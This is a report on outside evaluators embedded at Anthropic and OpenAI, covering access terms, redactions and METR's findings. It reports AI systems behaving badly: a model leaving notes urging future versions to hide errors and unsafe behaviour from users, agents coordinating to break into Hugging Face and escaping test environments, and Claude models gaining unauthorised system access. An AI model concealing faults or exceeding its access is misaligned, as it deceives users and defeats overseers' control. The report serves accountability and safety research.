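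### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and provides access to match. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

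Apollo Research has the most fully described pilot. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. This has already happened in a mild form. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

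Apollo Research will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

The team will get relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. This access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, from a list to which Apollo Research can suggest names.

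These limits affect some of the four claims more than others. One clear case of a model sabotaging its monitors would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But no amount of data from selected models and months could prove that claim, because sabotage might have happened in other models or months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, have warned that the access limits could leave Apollo Research without a definitive finding. The team can more easily determine whether one particular training run rewarded subversion, because it can inspect the rewards directly.

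METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run. Within those limits, METR decides what to look for and which experiments to try. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

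OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. In October, METR had said that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to the codebase and infrastructure comparable to what an employee working on similar questions would have, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The published accounts of the pilot don't say how large METR's team is or how long it will stay.

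Transluce has a different task: judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work from early December. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documentation, which contains OpenAI's written arguments that a model is safe enough.

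Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team. Transluce calls the access new and useful but says it is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

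Goodfire's role differs from that of the other assessors. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug them. They may see more of the models' internals than the other assessors do. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though some will be published. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work could well make the models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

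### How the two programmes compare

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Alignment and safeguards in training and internal use, with a set subject for each assessor |
| Who sets the questions | METR writes its own assessments; press reports mention no fixed list of questions | OpenAI and each assessor agree them beforehand; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
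| Systems open | Roughly those of the risk assessment teams, with three excluded categories | Selected models, data, test results and documents |
| Internal chat | Not mentioned in press reports; Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | None |
| Duration and renewal | Pledged as ongoing; no end date reported | Apollo Research four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no period reported for METR or Goodfire |

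Labs keep some secrets from most of their own staff, so "employee-like" access is vague unless a lab specifies which employees it means. Anthropic specifies its risk assessment teams, which is sensible because they write the arguments that a reviewer has to check. OpenAI specifies its researchers but promises only "some" of what they have, which could be a great deal or very little.

On its stated terms, Anthropic's arrangement does well against Amodei's three jobs. METR may report on the company's practices and incidents as well as its models, and nobody has announced an end date for its access. The excluded categories make the access incomplete, but "employee-like" is still a fair description. The evidence so far comes mainly from Anthropic's own account of the terms. METR's report will be a better guide because, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level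 Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said it will describe the limits on its access.

The more serious doubt is whether the team is large enough. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some material unreviewed. Krell works for a security vendor and is commenting from outside, but other evidence supports his concern. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

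OpenAI's pilots mainly address the third of Amodei's jobs, the alignment of models and training. Apollo Research may come across incidents while it studies internal use, but none of the four groups has a general brief to report them. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the primary purpose of an embedded evaluator.

The pilots also fall short of GovAI's recommendations. They cover alignment and some monitoring, but none of the announced questions is mainly about what agents are allowed to do. This gap is surprising after an incident in which agents escaped their test environment.

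### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal chat. Reviewers who can ask only about problems they already know of are unlikely to discover others, and Von Arx told NPR that conversations with staff help reviewers find their blind spots, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

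Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called the METR collaboration "extremely narrow" but considered the pilots a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and gave them worthwhile questions, but says the programme plainly does not meet Altman's pledge. He also points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. The pilots may well satisfy the Accord, so OpenAI seems to be falling back on the easier promise.

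The harshest critics are three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak now calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, but getting no good answer.

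Both are in a public dispute with their former employer, so they are hardly neutral. Mother Jones, which reached a similar verdict, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI. But Transluce, which signed one of the agreements and hopes for another, also says its access isn't employee-like, which makes the basic point hard to dispute.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for its key safety claims.

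The last argument has some merit. A team with a precise question and the right data may learn more in four months than a team told to look around. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research itself favours assessments built around specific claims. But someone has to choose the claims, and a lab is unlikely to suggest one it expects to fail. Apollo also warns there that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence.

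The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse, because it explains only why OpenAI might be unsure how to handle redactions or legal documents. It doesn't explain why access was limited to six weeks with selected models when OpenAI had promised employee-like access. Anthropic had turned that phrase into working terms a month earlier. It would be unfair to treat OpenAI's first phase as the final one, and the company may need short pilots to work out security and staffing. If so, it could say that the pledge still stands and give a date for meeting it.

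### What a compliance reviewer needs most

A compliance review depends more on evidence of what people at the company did than on access to its models. Much of the argument about access, however, is about which model versions reviewers can query and whether they can see the activations.

OpenAI's partial pause in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, is a good test case. To judge whether continuing some of the training broke the company's framework, a reviewer would want:

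- a full list of the training runs and internal uses of Astra that month, including any that the company's public statements left out;
- the dated test results, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to OpenAI's leadership;
- internal messages about what "cannot rule out" meant and whether the new controls were good enough;
- conversations with the engineers who had to carry out the pause, including engineers whom management didn't propose.

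The reviewer could do nearly all of this without seeing any of the model's activations. The first item is probably the most important, since nobody can check whether a training run followed a rule if they don't know about the run. Messages and conversations come next, because official records show what a company decided but often leave out what happened afterwards.

Training data and test logs help reviewers check the lab's factual claims. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that only the training records can show whether the lab trained the model to do well on that test. If it did, the score is poor evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

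Ongoing access also lets a reviewer be present when a lab makes decisions, which is its main practical advantage over a six-week visit, even an in-depth one. Labs make many of the relevant choices under time pressure, just before a release or during an incident, and a reviewer who arrives months later has to reconstruct them from documents.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably covers most of these needs. If its staff have the same tools as the risk teams, they should be able to see test results, incident records and at least some of the discussion behind a decision. Access to internal chat would make the arrangement much stronger, so Anthropic should say whether METR has it.

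The exclusion of legally privileged material could be the biggest gap in a reviewer's access. When managers ask the company's lawyers whether a decision would breach the safety framework, the answer is probably privileged, even though it is exactly what a compliance reviewer would want to read. California law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so more of these questions are likely to go to lawyers. Anthropic could reduce the problem by recording the facts and reasons for each decision separately from the legal advice.

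OpenAI's pilots offer good evidence about particular models but very little about whether the company complies with its own safety rules. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour. It will not assess whether OpenAI was entitled to start the run. Apollo Research will see monitoring records, but its stated tasks don't include checking OpenAI's response against the company's framework. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 comes closer to examining compliance, because OpenAI plans to share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

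## What have reviewers with deep access found, and how much can such reviews prove?

The embedded programmes of autumn 2026 are too new to judge by their results. Better evidence comes from four reviews that METR published between August and November 2026, three about Anthropic and one about an incident at OpenAI. METR found facts that outsiders could not have learned from public information, and it twice found that Anthropic's private evidence was less reassuring than its public case. But readers can check only part of this work.

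### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

When an AI model helps to build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and can contribute more to the model after that. Each round may also leave less time to check that the new model is safe. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether this cycle had begun at Anthropic, and it reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

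The project began before METR's embedded work at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the two are separate, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year's work for one person.

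METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers also gathered and analyzed data for the project, so METR was relying on employees of the company it was reviewing, though it could hardly have finished in eleven weeks without them.

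The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the index rises roughly as much in one year as it used to in two.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models make it very hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz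 notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Nobody outside Anthropic could have plotted the unreleased models without METR's kind of access.

A weaker version of the objection still stands. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 80,000 Hours calls this the strongest criticism it has seen. It also reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may well be true, but if so, Ord and METR are arguing from different evidence, and only METR can see all of it.

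The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although most versions came out near two. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considers a factor of 1.3 or 3 quite possible.

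METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

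The 80% figure is much less well supported than the 1.9 figure. Anyone can see how a change in the index produces a growth rate, but the public report omits most of the reasoning that connects the growth to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts somewhat in its favour. But team members still disagreed after seeing the private data.

### What Anthropic removed

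METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

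The missing material on bottlenecks would have been especially useful. METR saw no limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. If that is right, the acceleration could continue or increase. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Readers therefore have an important but tentative conclusion without the evidence they need to reach their own. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

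McCandlish defends the redactions because the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and because publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worries METR. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, and says this is a trade-off Anthropic is still weighing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who make the final judgement on its risk reports.

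The road map argument is good where the evidence describes a technique that a competitor could copy. It is less persuasive for summary figures, although a competitor might still learn from them where to look. Secrecy serves both Anthropic's commercial interests and its stated safety concern, so an outsider can't tell which explains a particular deletion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors, as long as Congress kept it confidential.

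Anthropic's right to redact appears to be narrower for METR's embedded work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes only limited redactions. This supports the milder account of METR's terms, under which its staff may see sensitive material but not publish it.

In addition to the redactions, Anthropic dropped a planned part of the assessment midway through, a check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the decision doesn't show that the answer would have been embarrassing. But Amodei called for pacing while the assessment was under way, and the division of computing power would have been useful evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

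### The public and private accounts of a doubling

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point when the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

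In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released together with the acceleration assessment. METR had access to the public report, a private version, and much of Anthropic's other internal data.

| Source | Account of the acceleration |
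|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private numbers, as run by METR | 1.97 |
| METR's review of the risk report, 5 November | The public report understated the acceleration, and the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| METR's separate assessment of the position in October | 1.9 on the benchmark index, and about 2 overall |
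| Anthropic's later filing for its stock market listing | Anthropic has crossed the threshold |

Anthropic's public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, since the private figure was 1.97. A reviewer who checked only its accuracy would have had to pass it. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that Anthropic was some distance from the threshold, when the private figure was within 2% of it. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

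The estimates are also far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval, which used more data, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If a threshold is meant as an early warning, a lab should treat it as crossed when its best estimate comes this close to it. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra in August.

Anthropic had one reasonable defence, which depends on what "twice as fast" means. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of present to past progress, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it adds about 0.7, so the acceleration due to AI alone would be about 1.7. If only AI's contribution counts, Anthropic could have been below the threshold even in October, whereas it had nearly reached the threshold in July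 if all causes count.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed over whether Anthropic should already have recognised a warning that its own rules required it to look for.

That decision also affects outside review, because crossing this threshold is one of the conditions that can make such a review compulsory under Anthropic's framework. Since Anthropic had decided that its models were still below the threshold, the framework apparently did not require it to bring in METR. It deserves credit for doing so anyway. But the rule has an obvious weakness if a lab can avoid a compulsory review by deciding that its own models are below the threshold, since that is the decision that most needs reviewing.

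METR had seen some of these problems earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey used as evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

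In the same review, METR warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly this situation at Anthropic. The May review needed far less access than the autumn one, and many of its criticisms were about the quality of the argument, so reviewers can sometimes find important weaknesses by reading a lab's case carefully.

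### Low risk because the models are limited

METR's review of 20 October dealt with a different chapter of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm because they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In that chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company made eight claims. Among other things, it argued that:

- its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities;
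- severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely;
- safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, and gave this as METR's best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

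Jurkovic and colleagues did a "relatively lightweight" review, working only from the internal version of the risk report. They did not have deep access in the same sense as the reviewers in the acceleration assessment. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and its comments on a draft did not change the conclusions.

Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had also found the private information on research acceleration less reassuring than the public information. Two cases from one company don't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to routinely give reviewers the internal version of a risk report.

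METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because limits on capabilities disappear as models improve, whereas good alignment training or strong monitoring might remain effective. METR's assessment suggests that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are growing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had trained newer models by the time METR published its review of the July models, so the low-risk conclusion needed updating almost immediately.

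Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem. It listed as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness may be more common than it thinks. These sensible cautions apply directly to the capability argument that METR mainly relied on.

### An incident at OpenAI, and what outsiders could establish

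The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

OpenAI asked for an outside investigation, and METR sent two of its own staff and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, for six days. They studied the models' behaviour and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July, and concluded that the agents had coordinated to attack Hugging Face over several days. Fortune (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they noted it.

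So the public learned much more about the evidence in this case than in METR's study of Anthropic's research. The difference probably comes more from the subject matter than from the companies. An account of what agents did in one incident reveals less about how to build a better model than internal data on algorithms and training would.

METR would need wider access to explain why the models behaved as they did, rather than only describe the incident in detail. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run AI classifiers over the training data, which could show how often similar incidents had happened during training. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests require at least partly retraining a model, so a few days on the premises would not be enough.

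The investigators could establish that the agents had acted together, but to fix that behaviour OpenAI would still need to know where it came from. If the company's training rewarded similar behaviour, a better-secured test environment would make another escape harder but leave the tendency in place.

Reviewers can also test a safeguard by attacking it. In a separate three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A demonstrated flaw is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of how well the system should work. The patches need a second test, since the only public evidence for them so far is OpenAI's own statement.

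### Preparing for a reviewer can help too

In a similar set of incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and found three cases. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The company used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

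Anthropic found the missing incident itself, because it was preparing material for METR. This is a rare example from a frontier lab of an effect similar to one seen in ordinary companies, where employees did better work when they expected an audit. It is only one case, and Anthropic might have noticed the gap anyway. Still, a review can be worthwhile even if the reviewer's final report contains nothing new.

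### Why good access does not cure weak tests

Even a reviewer with complete access has to rely on measurements, which are often poor. *BetterBench* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 recommended practices. Most neither reported whether differences in scores were statistically significant nor made their results easy to reproduce.

Anthropic has raised similar concerns, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In a November post, which Ryan covers in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, its researchers warn that results can change with small details of a test, such as the order of the possible answers. A test may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person who needed help.

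These weaknesses affect METR's reviews to different degrees. The acceleration assessment compares Anthropic's models with one another over time, so if the benchmarks overstated every model's ability by the same amount, the growth rate would still be right. Errors that change over time would distort it. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already answer most questions correctly and have little room to improve their scores. That would make recent progress look slower than it was. If Anthropic had begun to tune its models more closely to the benchmarks, recent progress would look faster than it was.

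The scores also don't show how much the models have improved at work that is hard to grade. METR limits its main estimate to well-specified tasks and explains why it might be too high or too low. Progress on tasks with checkable answers may exaggerate the wider improvement. But growth in the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. 80,000 Hours notes that mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI has been solving famous open problems.

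The conclusion of the misalignment review is harder to prove. A growth rate can be useful even if it is only roughly right, but a claim that a model has no dangerous hidden tendency can be wrong because of a single tendency the tests missed. Better access helps because reviewers can look for signs of test awareness inside the model or read records from real use, but no accepted test can yet show that such a tendency is absent. METR's agreement that risk was low is therefore a well-informed judgement, and a lab would misuse it by presenting it as an assurance that its models are safe.

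METR's reviews give much stronger support to narrower statements. Because METR had both versions of Anthropic's risk report, it could say with some authority that the public one understated the acceleration. It could also report that an argument relied on a miscounted survey, or that OpenAI's monitoring had particular gaps. Such findings require access and competence, but not a complete science of AI safety. Labs can also correct problems of this kind.

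### The labs agreed to all of this

Anthropic invited METR to examine its research, and OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Participation in an earlier pilot was also voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Its findings don't necessarily apply to the other eight. A company that expects a bad result has more reason to stay out, although some may have declined because of cost or security concerns, or may not have been invited.

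The labs that did take part still accepted some embarrassment. Anthropic let METR publish its finding on the understated acceleration shortly before a planned stock market listing, and OpenAI allowed a long outside account of a serious failure. Voluntary reviews can therefore produce unwelcome findings. But the companies decided when to invite METR and what it could see, and Anthropic was able to drop a line of inquiry halfway through. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

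## Who controls what reviewers publish and whom they talk to?

A lab that shows reviewers a great deal can still control what the public learns from them by editing their reports and deciding which employees they talk to and what they may do with the answers. According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR could tell the public that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions.

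### From lab approval to free publication

Under the weakest publication terms, a reviewer needs the lab's approval to publish. Even if the lab never refuses, a reviewer who knows that it can has a reason to write a report the lab will like. Under open-ended redaction, the lab can't block the report but can remove any non-public information, which is nearly all the evidence when the report is about the lab's internal systems. A better contract limits redaction to categories listed in advance, such as customer data. An even better one also lets the reviewer tell readers that the lab removed something and whether it mattered. Under free publication, the reviewer alone decides what to publish.

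The right to disclose redactions can go with either broad or narrow redaction, so the table shows it separately.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Place on the scale | What the lab can block or remove | Can the reviewer disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approval | The whole report | Not reported |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment | Approval | The whole report, though Anthropic removed nothing | Not needed |
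| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Open-ended redaction of an agreed summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Open-ended redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Yes; METR did so only when it thought them highly relevant |
| METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic | Open-ended redaction | Any non-public information | Yes |
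| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident | Redaction; limits not reported | Non-public information | Yes, if important |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction, plus a ban on one subject | Confidential information; results about internal-only models | Yes, if major, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction with a stated limit | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
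| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redaction limited to listed categories | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and it can dispute them |

None of these labs allows free publication. METR's embedded team comes closest. Anthropic says it cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, Reuters reported on 15 October. If information is removed, METR may describe what kind it was and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News.

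OpenAI's terms have been less consistent. After the monitoring test, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they also could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. Yet earlier that month, OpenAI had said its standard practice included letting evaluators disclose major redactions. Apollo Research's later terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, are a clear improvement, but they still allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which would leave readers unable to check it.

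A right to publish is also weaker if the company can leave the review. In the four-company pilot, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

Reviewers also censor themselves. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced its judgement in the pilot, including how readily it objected to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged worrying that they might deter other developers from inviting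 outsiders after a serious incident. Better publication terms can't remove that worry while labs decide whom to invite.

### The bargaining of October

In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

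Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones would need its approval until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. These denials still leave room for control, because a lab that does not approve the full text can control a great deal if it can remove whatever it considers confidential.

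Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, and the effect of this one depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the term covers every non-public fact, the lab has something close to a right to approve the whole report.

The parties discussed two other precautions against leaks. One was to have lab employees observe embedded teams at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak frankly. The other was to bar evaluators from being embedded at more than one lab at a time. That seems reasonable for individual researchers, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could take its place.

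Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed ways to tell the public more about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. Under its proposal, developers would allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and would disclose the scope of each assessment, the limits on access and any redactions.

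These are fairly modest requests. METR accepts that labs will keep some secrets and wants readers to know where the gaps are. If a review's scope isn't clear, a lab could present a good result on one training run as if it covered the whole company. Prompt publication matters too, because a judgement about one set of models is soon out of date.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team the next day. The terms largely meet the request on redactions, but press accounts don't mention a guarantee of private interviews.

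### What employees can tell a reviewer

Apollo Research has agreed to publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the team can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding. If the team's records don't cover that weekend, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that the company declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

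The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a careful reviewer would want to corroborate a serious allegation anyway. But when the records are missing, OpenAI may be the only one able to corroborate a claim about its own conduct. Asking for an attestation could also expose the employee if only three people knew about the weekend in question. It would be fairer to let Apollo Research publish an important but unconfirmed account, labelled as such and printed with OpenAI's reply, as long as this didn't identify the employee.

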